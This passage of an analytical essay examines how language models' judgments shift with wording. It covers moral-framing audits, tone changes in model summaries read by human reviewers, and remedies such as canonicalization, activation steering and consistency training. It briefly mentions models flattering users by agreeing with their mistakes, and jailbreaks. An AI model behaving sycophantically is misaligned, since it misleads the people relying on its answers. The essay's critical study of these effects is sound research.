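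Chance inflates these scores because each is the gap between the highest and lowest of four rates, and each rate is based on about 30 answers. A model that supported the action half the time under every form of the question would still score about 0.19 on average. Chance can't explain scores of 0.7 or more, but it makes small differences between the better models hard to interpret.

Their second audit, *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (2026), covers 16 models but adds little independent evidence, because nearly all the models it shares with the first have identical scores in both. It concludes that small open models treat prohibitions as permissions, because their support for the actions rose from 24% under "should" to 77% under "should not". Converting the published rates back into the models' answers suggests a different reading.

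| Form of the proposal | Chinese models agreed | American models agreed | Small open models agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 37% | 25% | 24% |
| Should not do it | 79% | 66% | 23% |
| Should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 39% | 32% | 31% |
| Should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 56% | 43% | 0% |

The small open models rejected both of the simple sentences about three quarters of the time. They may have ignored the word "not", as Elkins and Chun suggest, or they may have tended to disagree. Neither habit amounts to approving of robbery. Converted support shouldn't change at all, yet the audit also describes the Chinese models as moving in the right direction because theirs fell from 37% to 21%.

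Rejecting both sentences isn't always a contradiction either. Someone who thinks an action is permissible but not required can deny both that a person should do it and that they should not. There is no third option between "toxic" and "non-toxic", so the test by Hwang and colleagues measures inconsistency better.

The audit's evidence on size is weak. Parameter count explained about a quarter of the variation in scores, but all four open models had between 1 and 4 billion parameters, so the effect of size is hard to separate from other differences between open and commercial models.

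### Medical and financial dilemmas

Financial dilemmas averaged 0.65 in the second audit and medical ones 0.36. Elkins and Chun suggest that established medical ethics gives models clearer guidance, and they warn that loan applicants may face more errors than patients.

However, each field had only two dilemmas. The financial ones were robbing the store and withholding taxes from a tyrannical government, neither of which resembles a loan decision. One medical dilemma was whether a doctor should report a patient's specific plans to assault someone, and its score in the first audit was close to zero. The gap may therefore reflect how easy that case is, and it is weak evidence that models are safer to use in medicine than in finance.

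### Framing or comprehension?

The first audit's introduction gives another example, in which a model agrees that people "should do" something but disagrees that they "should not refuse" to do it. None of the four tested forms includes this double negative. It would mainly test comprehension, because the model has to cancel "not" against "refuse" before judging the action and could answer wrongly just by losing track of the negatives.

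A researcher could test whether a model misunderstands the proposal or judges it differently because of the wording by asking the model to restate it in plain words before judging it. If the restatement is wrong, the model has misunderstood. If the restatement is right and the verdict still changes with the wording, the wording has affected the judgment.

In the video game case, GPT-5's explanations show that it understood both questions but described the same response as specific in one answer and general in the other, which suggests that the wording affected its judgment. Qwen2.5 3B often answered no whatever the question, so it may have misunderstood the questions or just been biased toward answering no. The large improvement from small judges to large ones may therefore partly reflect better comprehension, while the contradictions that remain in the largest judges look more like framing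 effects.

### The person who reads the summary

Human reviewers often supervise important decisions, but they may read a model's summary of a case instead of the full record. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often such summaries change the tone of their sources. GPT-4o-mini labeled each source and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in an average of 26.4% of cases across all the models.

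| Model writing the summary | Tone changed, product reviews | Tone changed, news interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |

Size didn't clearly help, since the largest open model, Gemma 3, changed the tone more often than either Llama model. Most changes were to or from neutral. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the first four models switched between positive and negative in no more than 4% of summaries.

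A changed label doesn't always mean a misleading summary. In one example, a customer praised a tablet's apps and speed but returned it because of its storage, speakers and battery. GPT-3.5's summary kept most of the complaints and left out some of the praise, which changed the label from neutral to negative. The summary still seems fair, since the customer returned the tablet. The label also comes from a model judge, which had to choose a single tone for mixed texts.

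The effect on readers can be large. In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. But the researchers chose summaries with extreme changes in tone, so the 32-point gap isn't typical. Missing facts may also explain some of the gap. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes a headlamp summary that left out complaints about a stiff headband and an awkward charging port.

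These were low-stakes choices about consumer goods. Alessa told Live Science that similar shifts in summaries of health documents or school applications could affect how people see a patient or an applicant, but the study did not test this.

### Why a second reviewer may not be enough

A human reviewer catches a model's mistakes most reliably when the reviewer and the model tend to make different mistakes. If both read the same slanted summary or answer the same one-sided question, they are more likely to make the same mistake.

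In an invented example, half of the summaries of bad cases make the case look better than it is. A model judge and a human reviewer each wrongly approve 40% of the bad cases with misleading summaries and none of those with accurate ones, so each approves 20% of bad cases overall. If their errors were independent, both would approve 4% of bad cases (0.2 × 0.2). Because they read the same summaries, both approve 8% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4).

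Human review removes more than half of the model's errors in this example, but twice as many get through as you would predict from the separate error rates. Expertise is unlikely to solve the problem, since wording also affects doctors and judges. A reviewer who sees only one version of a case also has nothing to compare it with.

AI advice can also reduce people's biases, depending on the type of bias and the design of the AI. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, found this in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), which tested 3,793 British and American adults on four common biases. Framing was not one of them. The participants read the scenarios themselves, whereas a reviewer who reads only a model's summary depends on the model for the facts as well as the advice.

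## What makes answers steadier, and what does steadiness prove?

Rewriting a prompt to state a probability in both forms before the model reads it removes nearly all of the framing effect. Telling the model to ignore the wording does much less, and some instructions make its answers worse. But a model can give the same wrong answer to both wordings, so a remedy has to keep the answers good as well as make them consistent.

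### Stating both probabilities

Canonicalization rewrites an input into a standard form before the model makes a decision. Zhang and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the 32 conversational scenarios they had used to measure the noise floor. The model received one sentence containing both figures, whether the original message gave a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure. For comparison, they left the message unchanged and added an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative.

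| Prompt | Category change | Direct reversal | Increase in risk rating, loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.36 |
| With the instruction | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.15 |
| Canonicalized | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.01 |

At these rates, if a clinic submitted 1,000 cases, each once in the gain frame and once in the loss frame, the recommendation would change category in about 342 cases before canonicalization and 67 after it. Submitting the same frame twice would produce about 71 changes, because the noise floor is 7.1%. Direct reversals were too rare to show any improvement, with six in 1,152 comparisons before canonicalization and four after. Almost all the benefit therefore comes from fewer moves into or out of "uncertain".

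Disagreement fell to the noise floor because canonicalization made the gain and loss prompts identical, so any disagreement that remained had to be noise. Canonicalization removed the difference in wording that the models had been reacting to, but did not make them less sensitive to wording.

This makes the remedy dependable if the rewriting works. Zhang and colleagues knew where the probability appeared in each message. A real patient might write that "most people do fine", which gives no number to convert, or quote a relative risk reduction without the baseline risk. Software would have to find the figures in ordinary text and could misread them. The standard sentence also has to put one outcome first, and Zhang and colleagues put success first. Two hospitals that chose different orders could each get consistent advice and still disagree with each other.

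In DeKay's experiment, complete descriptions also reduced but did not remove the framing gap among people. Comparing this result with the models' puts people at a disadvantage, because DeKay's gain and loss versions still differed in wording.

### Telling the model to ignore the wording

The instruction Zhang and colleagues tested removed about two fifths of the category changes beyond the noise floor. Direct reversals rose from 6 to 18, but the researchers do not treat this increase as reliable evidence of harm.

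Bini and colleagues asked models, in a single sentence, to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility theory. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs. Asking models to answer as real-world retail investors lowered the share of rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points.

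They then added more detailed help on three questions about prospect theory, one of which was the choice between $1,500 for certain and a gamble. One prompt set out a four-step procedure:

1. List every level of wealth that each option could lead to.
2. Give each level a utility, with each extra dollar counting for less.
3. Multiply each utility by its probability.
4. Add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

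Step 1 tells the model to put the problem into a standard form itself, since the gain and loss versions lead to the same levels of wealth. But the procedure did no better than the one-sentence prompt. Rational answers fell by about 10 points, which could be due to chance.

Another prompt summarized prospect theory and told the model to avoid the mistakes it describes. This cut rational answers by about 29 points compared with the one-sentence prompt. Bini and colleagues suspect that too much information caused the drop. The summary may also have led the model to imitate people, since it explained how they usually choose.

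These results may not hold for models newer than the twelve in the study. The sample prompt asks for a choice first and then an explanation of under 50 words, so a model that answers in that order can't work through four steps before choosing. A reasoning model could, but nobody seems to have tried the same prompts on one.

An instruction can also disrupt a model's answers. *Framing Matters* reports that slanted retellings reversed 22% to 32% of decisions by three small models. When the prompt told the models to judge objectively, the figure rose to between 51% and 53%. Random choice would produce about the same figure, so it seems likelier that the models were choosing at random than that they had become more sensitive to slanted accounts. The conference version, *FRAGILE*, adds that prompts anchoring the decision to values did not reliably reduce the effect either.

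Whether a warning helps depends on the bias. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts meant to counteract several biases in three models. The prompts greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option on a list, but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on problems involving errors of judgment, such as relying on an irrelevant number or refusing to abandon a failing investment. The examples did not include gain and loss frames, but the drop in accuracy is another reason to test an instruction before relying on it.

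### Making the model restate the question

A model can also do the rewriting itself. In *DEFRAME*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) had models answer a question, restate it in the opposite frame, write a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and then revise the first answer.

They tested this method on social stereotypes. On one benchmark, the models read a short scenario about two people and were asked which of them fitted a description. Questions with negative wording usually drew more stereotyped answers than those with positive or neutral wording. The method reduced this difference by 92% on average across eight models, and reduced overall bias by 93%.

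However, the scenarios deliberately left out the information needed to answer, so the right answer was always "unknown". A model that answered "unknown" every time would have scored perfectly on both measures. The result doesn't show how well the method would work for a patient who needs a recommendation.

Restating the question in the opposite frame also wasn't always the most useful step. On a separate test of harmful responses, Llama 3.1 8B showed a 3.1-point difference between positive and negative wording. Just revising the answer reduced the difference to 2.4 points, writing a guideline first to 1.9, and adding the opposite frame to 1.7. On the stereotype questions about disability, by contrast, adding the opposite frame removed most of the remaining difference. Lim and colleagues' method needed four calls to the model for every question, while canonicalization needs only one if ordinary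 software can do the rewriting.

### Adjusting the model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can change the model's behavior without retraining it by altering these numbers while it runs. *Framing Matters* does this with a method called Valign.

The researchers first ask the model what values guide its decisions and record the resulting activations as a direction, w. They then compare activations for plain and retold versions of the same case, to find four directions, v₁ to v₄, that respond most to vividness and time horizon. When the model faces a new case, Valign adds a prompt about relying on core values and changes the activations, h, in two steps:

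h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − Σ (h* · vᵢ)vᵢ

The first line pushes the model toward its stated values, and α sets the strength of the push. The second removes the part of the activations that lies along the four sensitive directions. The table shows how often each model reversed its decision, averaged over the three kinds of retelling. The column for neutral paraphrases comes from the unmodified models.

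| Model | Neutral paraphrase | Slanted retelling | Slanted retelling with Valign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 29% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 22% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18% | 32% | 21% |

Valign brought the reversal rates of Mistral and Qwen close to the rate for neutral paraphrases. Llama's rate fell well below it, which suggests that Valign made Llama steadier in general, not just more resistant to slanted accounts. Llama may have improved, or it may now default to one answer. The reversal rate can't distinguish these possibilities, because a model that always chose option A would never reverse.

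The method also depends on the step that removes the sensitive directions. When the researchers left that step out, retellings that changed the time horizon reversed 46% of Llama's decisions, compared with 30% with no remedy. The method also requires access to a model's internal workings, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

Huang and colleagues give another reason for caution. They subtracted directions associated with several biases from the activations of two larger models and reduced bias scores by 26% to 32%. But random directions worked almost as well, so most of the reduction may have come from disturbing the activations in any way. Steering Qwen2.5 72B away from errors of judgment also lowered its results on 25 other tests by an average of 19 points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost less than one point.

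### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer when a question is worded differently. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) put each question to a small Qwen model in 4 to 15 templates. If more than half of the templates produced the same answer, they trained the model toward that answer on the others, which requires no answer key.

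Across 11 sets of questions, agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen templates produce the same answer, rose by 11.6 percentage points. The model's F1 score, a measure of correctness that counts both false alarms and missed cases, rose by 8.9 points. The improvement also held for templates the model had not seen in training.

A majority vote improves answers only if the model is usually right. If the model has a 60% chance of being right under each of 15 wordings, and its errors are independent, the majority will be right about 79% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, the majority will be right about 21% of the time, and training on the majority answer will make the model worse.

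Something similar happened when the model had to say whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its agreement with itself rose from 85% to 87%, while F1 fell from about 11 to 10 out of 100. Its answers were already steady but poor, and training made them slightly steadier and slightly worse. Hejabi and colleagues reported F1 because a model that gives everything the same label agrees with itself perfectly.

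Voting can also preserve a framing effect. If 10 of 15 templates describe survival and 5 describe death, the majority answer may just be the answer to the survival frame.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then trained it to give the same answer when the prompt contained something irrelevant, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer. After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models were less likely to agree with users' mistakes and did no worse on a broad test of knowledge.

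This method is harder to apply to framing because neither "90% live" nor "10% die" is a neutral version to use as the target. A developer could instead take the model's answer to a statement containing both figures, and train the model to give that answer to either frame. This would build canonicalization into the model, so software would no longer need to rewrite each message. But neither training study tested gain and loss frames, and if the model's answer to the combined statement is wrong, training will spread the error to every wording.

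### What a consistency check can find

Comparing a model's answers with one another can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a model says that an operation has a 70% chance of success and, in a separate conversation, that it has a 50% chance of failure. If the true chance of success is p, the two errors add up to at least 20 points:

|0.7 − p| + |0.5 − (1 − p)| ≥ 0.2

At least one estimate must therefore be wrong by 10 points or more, whatever p is. Such checks will matter more as people ask models questions that no expert can answer reliably.

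Passing the check proves much less. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients should have an operation, and compare two invented models:

| Model | Right, survival frame | Right, mortality frame | Advice that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says no | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Weighs each case | 900 | 800 | 100 to 300 |

The model that always answers no is perfectly consistent, but it would leave everyone who needs the operation without it. The other model's answers vary with the framing, but a patient would be far better off with it under either wording.

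A model that always answered "uncertain" would also eliminate every category change in the test by Zhang and colleagues. Nearly all the changes they found involved that answer, so a developer could improve the score just by making a model answer "uncertain" more often. Zhang and colleagues stress that consistent advice can still be bad. Most of their scenarios have no agreed right answer, so they could not measure whether canonicalization improved the recommendations.

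A test of steadiness should change the facts as well as the wording. If a treatment's chance of success rises from 20% to 80%, some recommendations should change. A model whose advice stays the same across all such pairs of cases is probably ignoring the probability. Chun and Elkins included such a check in their study of emotional pleas.

High accuracy can't replace a framing test either. Most exams present each case in only one wording. Even if a model is right on 85% of yes-or-no questions under each of two wordings, its answers could differ on up to 30% of them, because the errors may fall on different questions. Skill at questions with a right answer is also weak evidence of how a model makes choices that depend on weighing outcomes, as GPT-4's results in Wang and Redelmeier's study showed.

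A hospital choosing a model would therefore need several results from the same cases: the model's accuracy under each frame, how often category changes and direct reversals occur compared with the noise floor, and how often the advice changes when the facts do. Where doctors disagree about the right answer, the hospital could at least ask them to judge the recommendations without telling them which frame produced each one.

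### One model, many patients

Even if doctors and a model are equally sensitive to wording on average, their errors can be distributed very differently. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same condition, and the wording on a form has a 17% chance of changing a given doctor's advice. If each patient sees a different doctor and the doctors react independently, the wording will affect about 170 patients. The typical variation around that number (the standard deviation) is:

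√(1,000 × 0.17 × 0.83) ≈ 12 patients

Now suppose all 1,000 consult the same model, and its advice for this condition is fixed under each wording. The form will affect either everyone or no one. If the model is sensitive to the wording for 17% of conditions, the average is still 170 patients per condition, but the standard deviation is:

1,000 × √(0.17 × 0.83) ≈ 376 patients

Real cases fall between these extremes. Doctors share textbooks and training, and a frame tends to push them in the same direction. A model's answers vary from run to run, especially when a decision is close. Patients also differ in ways that matter more than the form. But using the same model in many hospitals makes it more likely that the same error will reach a large group of similar patients.

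Such errors are harder to notice. When doctors react differently to a form, some patients hear conflicting advice and may ask why. If every hospital uses the same model and the same form, the advice will match everywhere and look like a consensus. But a repeated error is easier to correct once someone finds it, because one change to the software can put the figures in a standard format for every patient.

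Who chooses the words also matters. A form's author, a drug company or a patient who wants a particular treatment could test both frames on a widely used model hundreds of times and keep the one that produces the preferred answer. Doing the same with doctors would take a large survey. Canonicalization removes the choice between success and failure rates, but the writer can still choose which outcome to report, over what period, and which facts to emphasize. The designer of the standard form makes some of those choices for everyone who uses it.
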